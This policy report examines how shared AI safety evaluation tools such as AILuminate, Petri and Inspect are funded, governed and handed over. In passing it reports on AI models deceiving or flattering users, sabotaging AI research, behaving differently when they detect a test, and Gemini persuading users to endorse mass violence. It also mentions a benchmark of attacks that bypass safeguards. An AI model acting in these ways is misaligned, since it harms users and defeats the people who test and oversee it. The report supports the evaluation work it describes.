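MLCommons grew out of a group that compared how fast computers ran AI. MLCommons' *Our Members* describes the organization as "community-funded", with more than 125 members. In 2024, its *Join Our Community* listed a voting membership at $15,000 a year, plus a one-time fee of $15,000. Individuals, academics and very small companies could join for free.

At that price, 49 paying members would cover the $725,000 a year estimated earlier for a classifier in eight languages. MLCommons may well have that many, but their dues must also pay for its other tests. Some members, such as NetApp and MiTAC Computing, sell storage or servers and probably joined for the speed tests, which help them sell their products. If so, AILuminate benefits from the dues of companies that would have little reason to fund a safety classifier on its own.

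AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 12 categories, such as violent crimes and defamation. It has 12,000 practice prompts and another 12,000 that MLCommons keeps secret for official tests (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). Volunteers led the eight teams that developed the benchmark, and a working group open to anyone chose the categories by consensus. MLCommons' contractors handled most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

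MLCommons built AILuminate's classifier, which it calls the evaluator, from several models so that no single developer's product would decide the results. It considered the guard models Llama Guard, WildGuard, AegisGuard and ShieldGemma, along with general models from Meta and Mistral. Two companies supplied people to label sample answers, and three people voted on each answer. MLCommons then trained some of the models on those labels and wrote special instructions for others.

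Each model's verdict also depends on how sure it is. If a model gives a probability *p* that an answer is safe, its uncertainty is:

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*)

This quantity, called entropy, is about 0.06 when the model is 99% sure and 0.67 when it is 60% sure, using natural logarithms. MLCommons can set a threshold and, for example, treat any "safe" verdict with higher entropy as "unsafe". A final rule combines the models' verdicts into one. MLCommons chose it mainly to miss as few harmful answers as possible and to give repeatable results. People check a small sample of the verdicts.

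Because of this caution, the evaluator often marks harmless answers as harmful, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that most grades compare a model with a reference system, whose score has the same bias. The reference is whichever of the two best small open models scores worse. A model is graded "Very Good" if its rate of harmful answers is no more than half the reference's, and "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference's.

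Comparing a model with the reference removes only part of the evaluator's bias. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the reference 2%, which should earn the model "Very Good". If the evaluator catches every harmful answer but also marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful, the measured rates become 2.98% and 3.96%. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the model gets only "Good". False alarms affect the top grade, "Excellent", even more, because it requires a measured rate of no more than 0.1%, or 12 answers in 12,000. At the same false-alarm rate, the evaluator would wrongly mark about 240 of a perfectly safe model's answers as harmful.

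MLCommons has since built a second benchmark, for attacks meant to bypass a model's safeguards. It uses AILuminate's evaluator and grading logic. In its FAQ for the draft version, MLCommons says the evaluator's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions".

### Who may use AILuminate's evaluator

Outsiders can't download the evaluator. MLCommons keeps the choice of models, the training labels and the combining rule secret because a developer with a copy could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score without making the chatbot fully safe. MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out four versions of the test:

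| Version | Prompts | Evaluator | May users publish the results under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Llama Guard or another open model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' licence | An open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under MLCommons' licence | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

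Users access the private evaluator through a hosted endpoint. MLCommons has more sources of money than Perspective had, but if it closed the service, nobody outside MLCommons could grade a new model on the same scale. The offline versions would still run, but they usually rely on Meta's Llama Guard, and Meta has announced no plans for another version of it. A consortium with many funders can therefore still depend on one company for part of its toolkit.

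MLCommons also took over Dynabench, a platform where people write questions designed to make models fail. Dynabench started at Meta, which no longer wanted to run it alone and transferred it to MLCommons in 2022. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective was never transferred in this way. In September 2026, the menu on MLCommons' home page, *Better AI for Everyone*, listed AILuminate and eleven other benchmarks but not Dynabench. Dynabench may still be running, but it would be worth checking whether it has an active maintainer before planning to use it.

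### What Anthropic handed to Meridian Labs

Petri is a free set of tests for tendencies such as deceiving users, flattering them or helping with harmful requests. It came out of Anthropic's programme for outside research fellows and appeared in October 2025. One language model, the auditor, acts out a situation with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the whole exchange. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

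On 7 May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. Anthropic said it did this because others in the industry are more likely to see Petri's results as neutral and credible if no AI company controls it. It compared the move to its earlier donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

The handover came with a new version, Petri 3.0. Users can now change the auditor without changing how the test treats the target model. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use, because a model that detects a test may behave differently. Petri also works with Bloom, Anthropic's tool for examining one behaviour in depth.

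Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention money, and it is unclear who funds Meridian, how long its budget will last, or whether Anthropic contributes. Meridian can be confused with the Meridian Institute, an unrelated body that once managed a safety fund for Anthropic and other AI companies.

Petri's new home protects the test's code, but each tester still has to choose, pay for and record a judge model. The owner of a commercial model charges for every exchange the model grades and can retire it at a few months' notice. A tester who uses Claude to judge Claude also loses some of the independence that the handover was meant to secure.

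### Funders whose models the tools grade

The main objection to pooled funding is that the companies with the most money to give often make the models being tested. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the non-profit AVERI on the principle that AI companies shouldn't judge the safety of their own models (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). A company that pays for a classifier could influence what counts as harm, which mistakes get fixed, or which results are published.

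MLCommons has clear conflicts of this kind. The AILuminate paper lists MLCommons' founder and president, Peter Mattson, as a Google employee, and AILuminate grades Google's models. Sponsors could have their own models included in the first round of results. Developers can also keep their systems out of the results. On one results page, MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, three systems are graded "Good" or better. Another three, from xAI, Tencent and Nvidia, are listed under "Opt Out" because their developers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to omit the results. The AILuminate paper's first-named author worked at Nvidia.

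None of this shows that anyone changed a grade, and MLCommons disclosed all of it. But the opt-outs limit what readers can learn from the published list, which makes the industry look safer than it is if developers withdraw poor results more often than good ones. The "Good" grades also need careful interpretation, because MLCommons' choice of reference guarantees that at least two small open models will get "Good" or better, however many harmful answers they give.

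MLCommons answers the objection partly with secrecy. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the evaluator. This protects a first test well but later ones less, because a model that runs on its developer's own servers receives the secret prompts there, and the developer could keep them. MLCommons keeps extra prompts in reserve so it can replace some and look for signs that a model has learned the old ones. It can also permanently ban a system from the benchmark if the developer breaks the rules, for example by advertising the result for a version other than the one tested.

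Open code allows a different kind of check, since outsiders can read and change it. ROOST's Osprey and Coop are open, as is Meridian's Petri. At MLCommons, the software that runs AILuminate is open, but the evaluator that determines the grade is not. Open code doesn't settle who should define harm. ROOST leaves content rules to the platforms, but a tester who gets gpt-oss-safeguard through the ROOST Model Community is using a tool made by one of ROOST's funders.

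None of the three bodies has published a full outside audit of its graders' results. MLCommons comes closest to describing its own weaknesses. The AILuminate paper includes a long questionnaire that lists ways the benchmark could fail and the protections MLCommons has and hasn't adopted. The questionnaire is unusually frank, but the people who vouched for its answers, listed only as "Peter and Kurt", appear to be two of the paper's own authors. The UK AI Security Institute's use of Petri is also encouraging, but it isn't an audit.

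Spreading the funding makes one company's departure less damaging and brings in rivals who will object if the tool favours somebody else. The evidence of spread funding is strongest for MLCommons, which has many members and a mixed board. ROOST has at least nine founding funders but hasn't published what share each contributes. Roblox, which makes its own guard model, co-chairs ROOST's technical committee. Meridian's funders aren't known, so it's unclear whether its funding is spread.

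Competing funders are less likely to object to a rule that benefits all of them. If every funder's model gives risky financial advice, for instance, the funders may all prefer a lenient definition of that harm. Universities and civil society groups therefore need real votes on definitions, and the body should publish any dissent.

Testers can check for themselves whether the classifier favours its funders' models. If they already measure its errors separately for each model, they only need to compare the results for funders' models with those for other companies' models. The people who label the answers should not know whose model wrote them.

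### What a handover agreement should contain

A company that wants to stop maintaining a classifier can hand it to one of these bodies, as Meta did with Dynabench and Anthropic with Petri. Petri was fairly easy to move because it consists mostly of code and instructions. A trained classifier such as Perspective, which Google is closing without a handover, needs much more. The agreement should cover:

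- The weights of every version that researchers have used, separately for each language where they differ, with dates, hashes and the software needed to run them. The licence should let the new maintainer alter the weights and pass them on.
- The labels on the training and test data, including each reader's individual answer. A majority vote hides how often people disagreed. Where the owner can't lawfully share the texts, it should say which ones are missing.
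- The annotation guidelines, meaning the instructions that readers followed, in every edition. Without them, new readers will apply a slightly different idea of harm, and the scores will change even if the model does not.
- The name, and who may use it for a retrained version. Users need to know whether a new score under an old name is comparable with earlier ones.
- Hosting, with a period in which the old and new services run side by side. The old address should direct users to the new service for at least a year, since many will not read the announcement.
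- Transitional money, with dates and amounts.

The old owner of the eight-language classifier costed earlier might pay the full £536,800 in the first year and half that in the second, about £805,000 in total. This would give the new maintainer two years to find other funders, and the old owner's share would fall as those funders joined. An owner unwilling to pay that much could at least fund the frozen research service described earlier, at about £38,500 a year plus wages.

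The agreement should also name who takes over if the new maintainer closes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Meridian Institute at first managed the fund, which was backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum, which the same four companies had founded, then took over the fund. If a classifier grades those companies' models, the agreement should name a successor that none of them controls.

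## Paying with government and philanthropic money

A government can tax everyone who might benefit from a shared classifier, while a consortium has to persuade its members to pay. In the earlier example of 40 groups sharing a classifier, a government could pay the whole bill, and no group would have to worry about whether the others paid. Foundations can't tax, but they can pay for a tool without needing to gain from it themselves.

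Governments also need to measure harmful content for their own work. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all impose duties that assume someone can measure it. If a regulator uses a company's free classifier, the company could withdraw it during an investigation.

Taxes solve the free-rider problem only inside one country. British taxpayers paid for Inspect, the testing framework, and American officials use tests built on it. Each government has some reason to wait for another to pay, as the 40 groups did. Britain can still benefit overall if Inspect is worth more to the country than it spent, especially as foreign users send back improvements.

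### Four ways to pay

| Form | Example | What the maintainer gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | The British officials who built Inspect | Wages for as long as the department keeps the team | Ministers can move the team to other work |
| Contract | Britain's four-year agreement with the National Physical Laboratory | A fixed sum for agreed work | The supplier may neglect whatever the targets leave out |
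| Research grant | German support for the archive of Perspective scores | A fixed sum for a project | The money ends with the project |
| Standing maintenance fund | Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on open-source software | A place to apply for upkeep year after year | Many tools compete for the same money |

The German grant is a rare case of public money going to a shared moderation classifier. Hartmann and colleagues thank an EU recovery fund, the Flemish government and the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre funded by the German research ministry and the State of Berlin. That support helped save Perspective's scores, but it doesn't pay anyone to maintain a successor.

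### Britain's institute and Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, released Inspect, a shared testing tool, in May 2024. It is free under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code. AISI developed Inspect with the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI tools for public services, according to Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024). OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes the tool's main purpose as helping researchers, safety organisations, governments and AI developers work together.

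Many organizations outside AISI now use Inspect, its testing framework. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests advanced models, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code. Other governments also use it. Inspect had just over 50 contributors when Allaire described it in *Announcing Inspect Evals* in late 2024, and more than 240 by June 2026. AISI chose which users to quote, but Apollo and METR probably wouldn't have rebuilt their own work around a tool they found unreliable.

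On 18 June 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the equipment and working methods around Inspect. It covers how to run untrusted code safely, keep a record of calls to commercial models and host the largest open-weight models. The hosting advice could help a group run its own judge model instead of renting one, if it can afford the computers.

Inspect is publicly funded software for running tests, not a classifier, so a tester who wants a judge model usually has to get one from somebody else. A group that uses an OpenAI model as its judge could therefore lose it when OpenAI retires that model.

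It is unclear how much of Inspect's upkeep AISI still pays for. JJ Allaire, who created the framework while working at AISI, is now a founder of Meridian Labs, and volunteers have written some of the code. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, though most presumably work on other things.

AISI also pays outsiders. Its contract with Arcadia Impact for Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests, covered fewer engineers than the work needed. A DSIT notice from July 2025 describes a much larger contract, worth £5 million before tax, for research and evaluations that inform the government's decisions about AI. Contracts like this may fund work that uses shared tools heavily without funding repairs to those tools.

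AISI's total budget is not the obstacle. DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, to "maintain current operations", though DSIT calls such figures a guide. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on 24 October. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the Budget, four days later, included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. It is unclear how many years the £120 million covers. Spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, it would raise AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million a year.

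The eight-language classifier discussed earlier would cost £536,800 a year, less than 1% of the £60 million. Arcadia had to ask donors for about £37,000 in a year when AISI had £66 million, and AISI could have paid that amount if it had given upkeep a higher priority. The Treasury says the new money is for research, testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, so maintainers of shared tools may not get any of it.

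### What the United States, the EU and Canada pay for

Other governments use shared testing tools, but there is less evidence that they pay for them. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR and the research organisation RAND among the collection's users. CAISI has also adopted a common format for recording test results, developed by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members. How much CAISI spends on maintaining the collection, the format or any shared classifier is not established.

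The same is true of the EU AI Office, which gained binding powers over the most advanced models on 2 August 2026. Before that date, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) said the office had a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity to do so. Non-profits were developing the tests, and Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donors' money, gave two of them $700,000. Private donors were paying for measurements that a public regulator needed, which gave them some influence over what the regulator could measure first.

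Canada has contributed to at least one shared tool, Inspect Evals, which the Vector Institute in Toronto helped AISI and Arcadia Impact launch. Canadian governments partly fund the institute, but how much public money went into Inspect Evals is not established. The partnership between ROOST and Mila in Quebec came without a published budget. Canadian figures are easier to find by searching for the Canadian AI Safety Institute's full name, because it shares the initials CAISI with the American body.

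Someone who needs a figure for spending on shared classifiers can ask each body for contracts that require bug fixes, new versions or hosting for a named tool. A government's total testing budget doesn't show this spending, since the government could spend millions on tests that use a free classifier and nothing on the classifier itself.

### What foundations pay for

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for better tests of AI capabilities until 14 April 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* covered new benchmarks for AI agents, the science of testing, and access and infrastructure for outside testers. The suggestions for infrastructure included moving existing tests to Inspect and "building tools for designing model graders" (judge models).

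Open Philanthropy did not include upkeep among its suggestions, but it didn't rule it out either. It directed later applicants to its general programme on AI governance, so a maintainer could still apply for upkeep funding. The first form takes about an hour, and a full proposal takes two to six hours. The size and duration of the resulting grants are unclear.

If a grant of this kind pays for moving a test to Inspect but not for later repairs, AISI, its contractors or volunteers have to cover those repairs. Open Philanthropy paid to coordinate volunteers on Inspect Evals, which is not the same as paying for a permanent engineer.

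Founders Pledge made five grants in the first half of 2026, worth $1,164,600 in total:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose | Stated length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of manipulation for the EU AI Office | None |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A team running manipulation tests for the same office | Six months |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results | None |
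| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions | None |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations | None |

Founders Pledge doesn't mention the upkeep of a classifier or scoring tool in any of the five grants. About a third of the money went to advocacy and coordination, which may help AISI survive but won't pay for repairs to these tools. The EvalEval grant comes closest to funding shared measurement. Founders Pledge says the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers don't record the conditions, and the dashboard should make these differences easier to see. Somebody will have to keep adding results to it after the $63,000 runs out.

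In earlier work, FAR.AI used a new test to find that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Somebody has to keep FAR.AI's test and its scorer working to learn whether the fault returns in a later version of Gemini.

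Founders Pledge has already accepted the main argument for paying for upkeep. It funded Future Matters to run "standing coordination infrastructure no single organization can sustain alone". Two of the groups that Future Matters runs came from organisations that couldn't keep them going. The maintainer of a shared classifier could make much the same case for funding.

### Short grants and the appeal of new tools

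The earlier budget covers two releases of the classifier a year, so a grant as short as Apart's would pay for only one. The classifier's engineer would have to start looking for another job or grant almost immediately.

Public bodies can commit money for longer. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a contract with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's institute for measurement standards, worth £10.5 million before tax from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about £2.6 million a year, nearly five times the cost of the classifier. But DSIT wants the centre to speed up "the creation of new testing and evaluation tools", and its targets are for research outputs, joint projects and events. The laboratory could meet all of them without fixing any existing tools, so a long contract doesn't ensure maintenance unless the buyer asks for it.

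Funders have a good reason to want new tests: a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them, and repairing it may waste money. Open Philanthropy noted that models already scored close to the maximum on some benchmarks. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, a 2024 version of Claude equalled or beat human experts in two of five categories.

This argument is much weaker for classifiers. A harder set of prompts still needs something to score the answers, and a classifier that worked on the old answers may do worse on the new ones. Funders who pay for new tests therefore create more work for whoever maintains the classifier.

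One remedy is to include upkeep in the grant that builds a tool, but funders may underestimate how much to set aside. Suppose a foundation has $500,000 for a new classifier, and upkeep costs 25% of the building cost each year, as Ofcom assumes for simpler tools. If the foundation spends $400,000 on building, the rest covers one year of upkeep. To cover four years, it could spend only $250,000 on building. Many funders would find it hard to choose the less ambitious classifier, but the larger one would need another funder after a year.

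### Changes of government, and who defines harm

AISI released Inspect under a Conservative government, and Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrower remit makes the institute unlikely to take on a successor to Perspective.

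Founders Pledge wrote in 2026 that political support for AISI had weakened and that a government could quickly dismantle what had taken years to build. It had a reason to stress the danger because it was explaining a grant to defend AISI, but DSIT's plans did include a 9% cut from 2026. Within months, the Treasury turned the planned cut into an increase by adding £120 million. A maintainer would welcome the extra money, but such changes in funding make it hard to promise an engineer a job until 2030.

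Testing seems to survive political change best when it serves national security. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for the US government to evaluate advanced models' hacking abilities before release, and much of Britain's new AI funding is for biological and cyber threats. Classifiers that detect insults or election falsehoods don't have this protection from political change.

A long contract makes a sudden funding cut harder, and an open licence limits the damage if one happens. If AISI closed, everyone could keep using Inspect, and Meridian Labs or METR could continue to develop it. An endpoint hosted on a government server would need a second operator ready to take over.

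Some people will object to any state role in deciding what counts as harmful speech. Critics accused even Google of censorship when it released Perspective. A government that pays for a classifier could press its maintainer to mark an opposition slogan as toxic. Even without pressure, a maintainer who hopes for another contract could avoid labels that would annoy ministers.

The usual reply is to have the government pay for engineers, labels and servers while an independent board writes the definition of harm and publishes the labelling rules. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a legitimate definition doesn't require everyone to agree. They want maintainers to record how labels vary with the labeller and the group a text targets. Outsiders could then check whether the classifier treats one side's language more harshly. Companies that define harm today rarely publish this much information.

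That reply works only if the government can't easily replace the board or read the labellers' personal details, so it is more convincing in some countries than in others. There is little dispute about what counts as harmful in instructions for making nerve agents, so a government can fund a classifier for them on its own. For insults and political speech, money from several countries and foundations would be safer, because no single government could threaten to end the work.

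### What the CVE list shows about a single public payer

Computer security has already had a scare over a shared public tool, the CVE list. The list gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own number, so that companies and governments know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with US government money.

In a letter made public on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. If it had expired, old records would have stayed available, but MITRE would have stopped adding new ones. A saved copy of a classifier has a similar limit, because it stays available but isn't updated.

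Google gave Perspective's users almost a year's notice, while most users of the CVE list had about a day. Public funding is therefore not always more predictable than company funding. The US government had a stronger reason to step in, however, because its own agencies relied on the list.

Several members of the CVE board responded by announcing the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to free the list from dependence on one government. In May 2025 the EU's cybersecurity agency opened a European vulnerability database, which EU law had required since before the scare. Users can turn to a second database if the first one closes. However, if separate bodies number the same flaw differently, users have to match the numbers, much as testers have to reconcile scores from two classifiers. The extension kept the same government paying and allowed more time to work out a new arrangement.

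### Matching the money to the work

Grants suit building a classifier because the work has an end and may fail. A foundation can pay a university group to label data, train a first version and publish its error rates, then decide whether the classifier is worth maintaining. The grant should name a possible maintainer and pay for the handover, since researchers often leave when a project ends.

Contracts of three to five years suit maintenance work. They should include the response targets and error-rate checks recommended earlier, and require the buyer to give at least 12 months' notice if it doesn't intend to renew. If two or more funders share the cost, their contracts should end in different years. With three equal funders on three-year terms, for example, only a third of the budget would come up for renewal each year. A government could reasonably use in-house staff instead to maintain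 a tool it uses every day, as AISI does with Inspect.

Neither a grant nor a contract helps much when a payer leaves suddenly. Arcadia's appeal and the CVE extension were both improvised, and a reserve would have made them less urgent. A reserve to cover half a year of upkeep for the eight-language classifier would need £268,400. Separate reserves of that size for twenty similar tools would total about £5.4 million. A shared reserve, sized for no more than two emergencies at a time, would need only £536,800, or £26,840 per tool.

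The reserve would need clear limits, such as six months of support for each tool and payment only after a funder has left. Otherwise its members might use it to put off finding new money. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic societies, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research, to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, which could also take custody of tools that companies retire. The group could hold the reserve without belonging to any one government or AI company. But a recession or a change of government could hit many of the twenty tools in the same year, and a reserve of £536,800 would keep all twenty going for only about 18 days.
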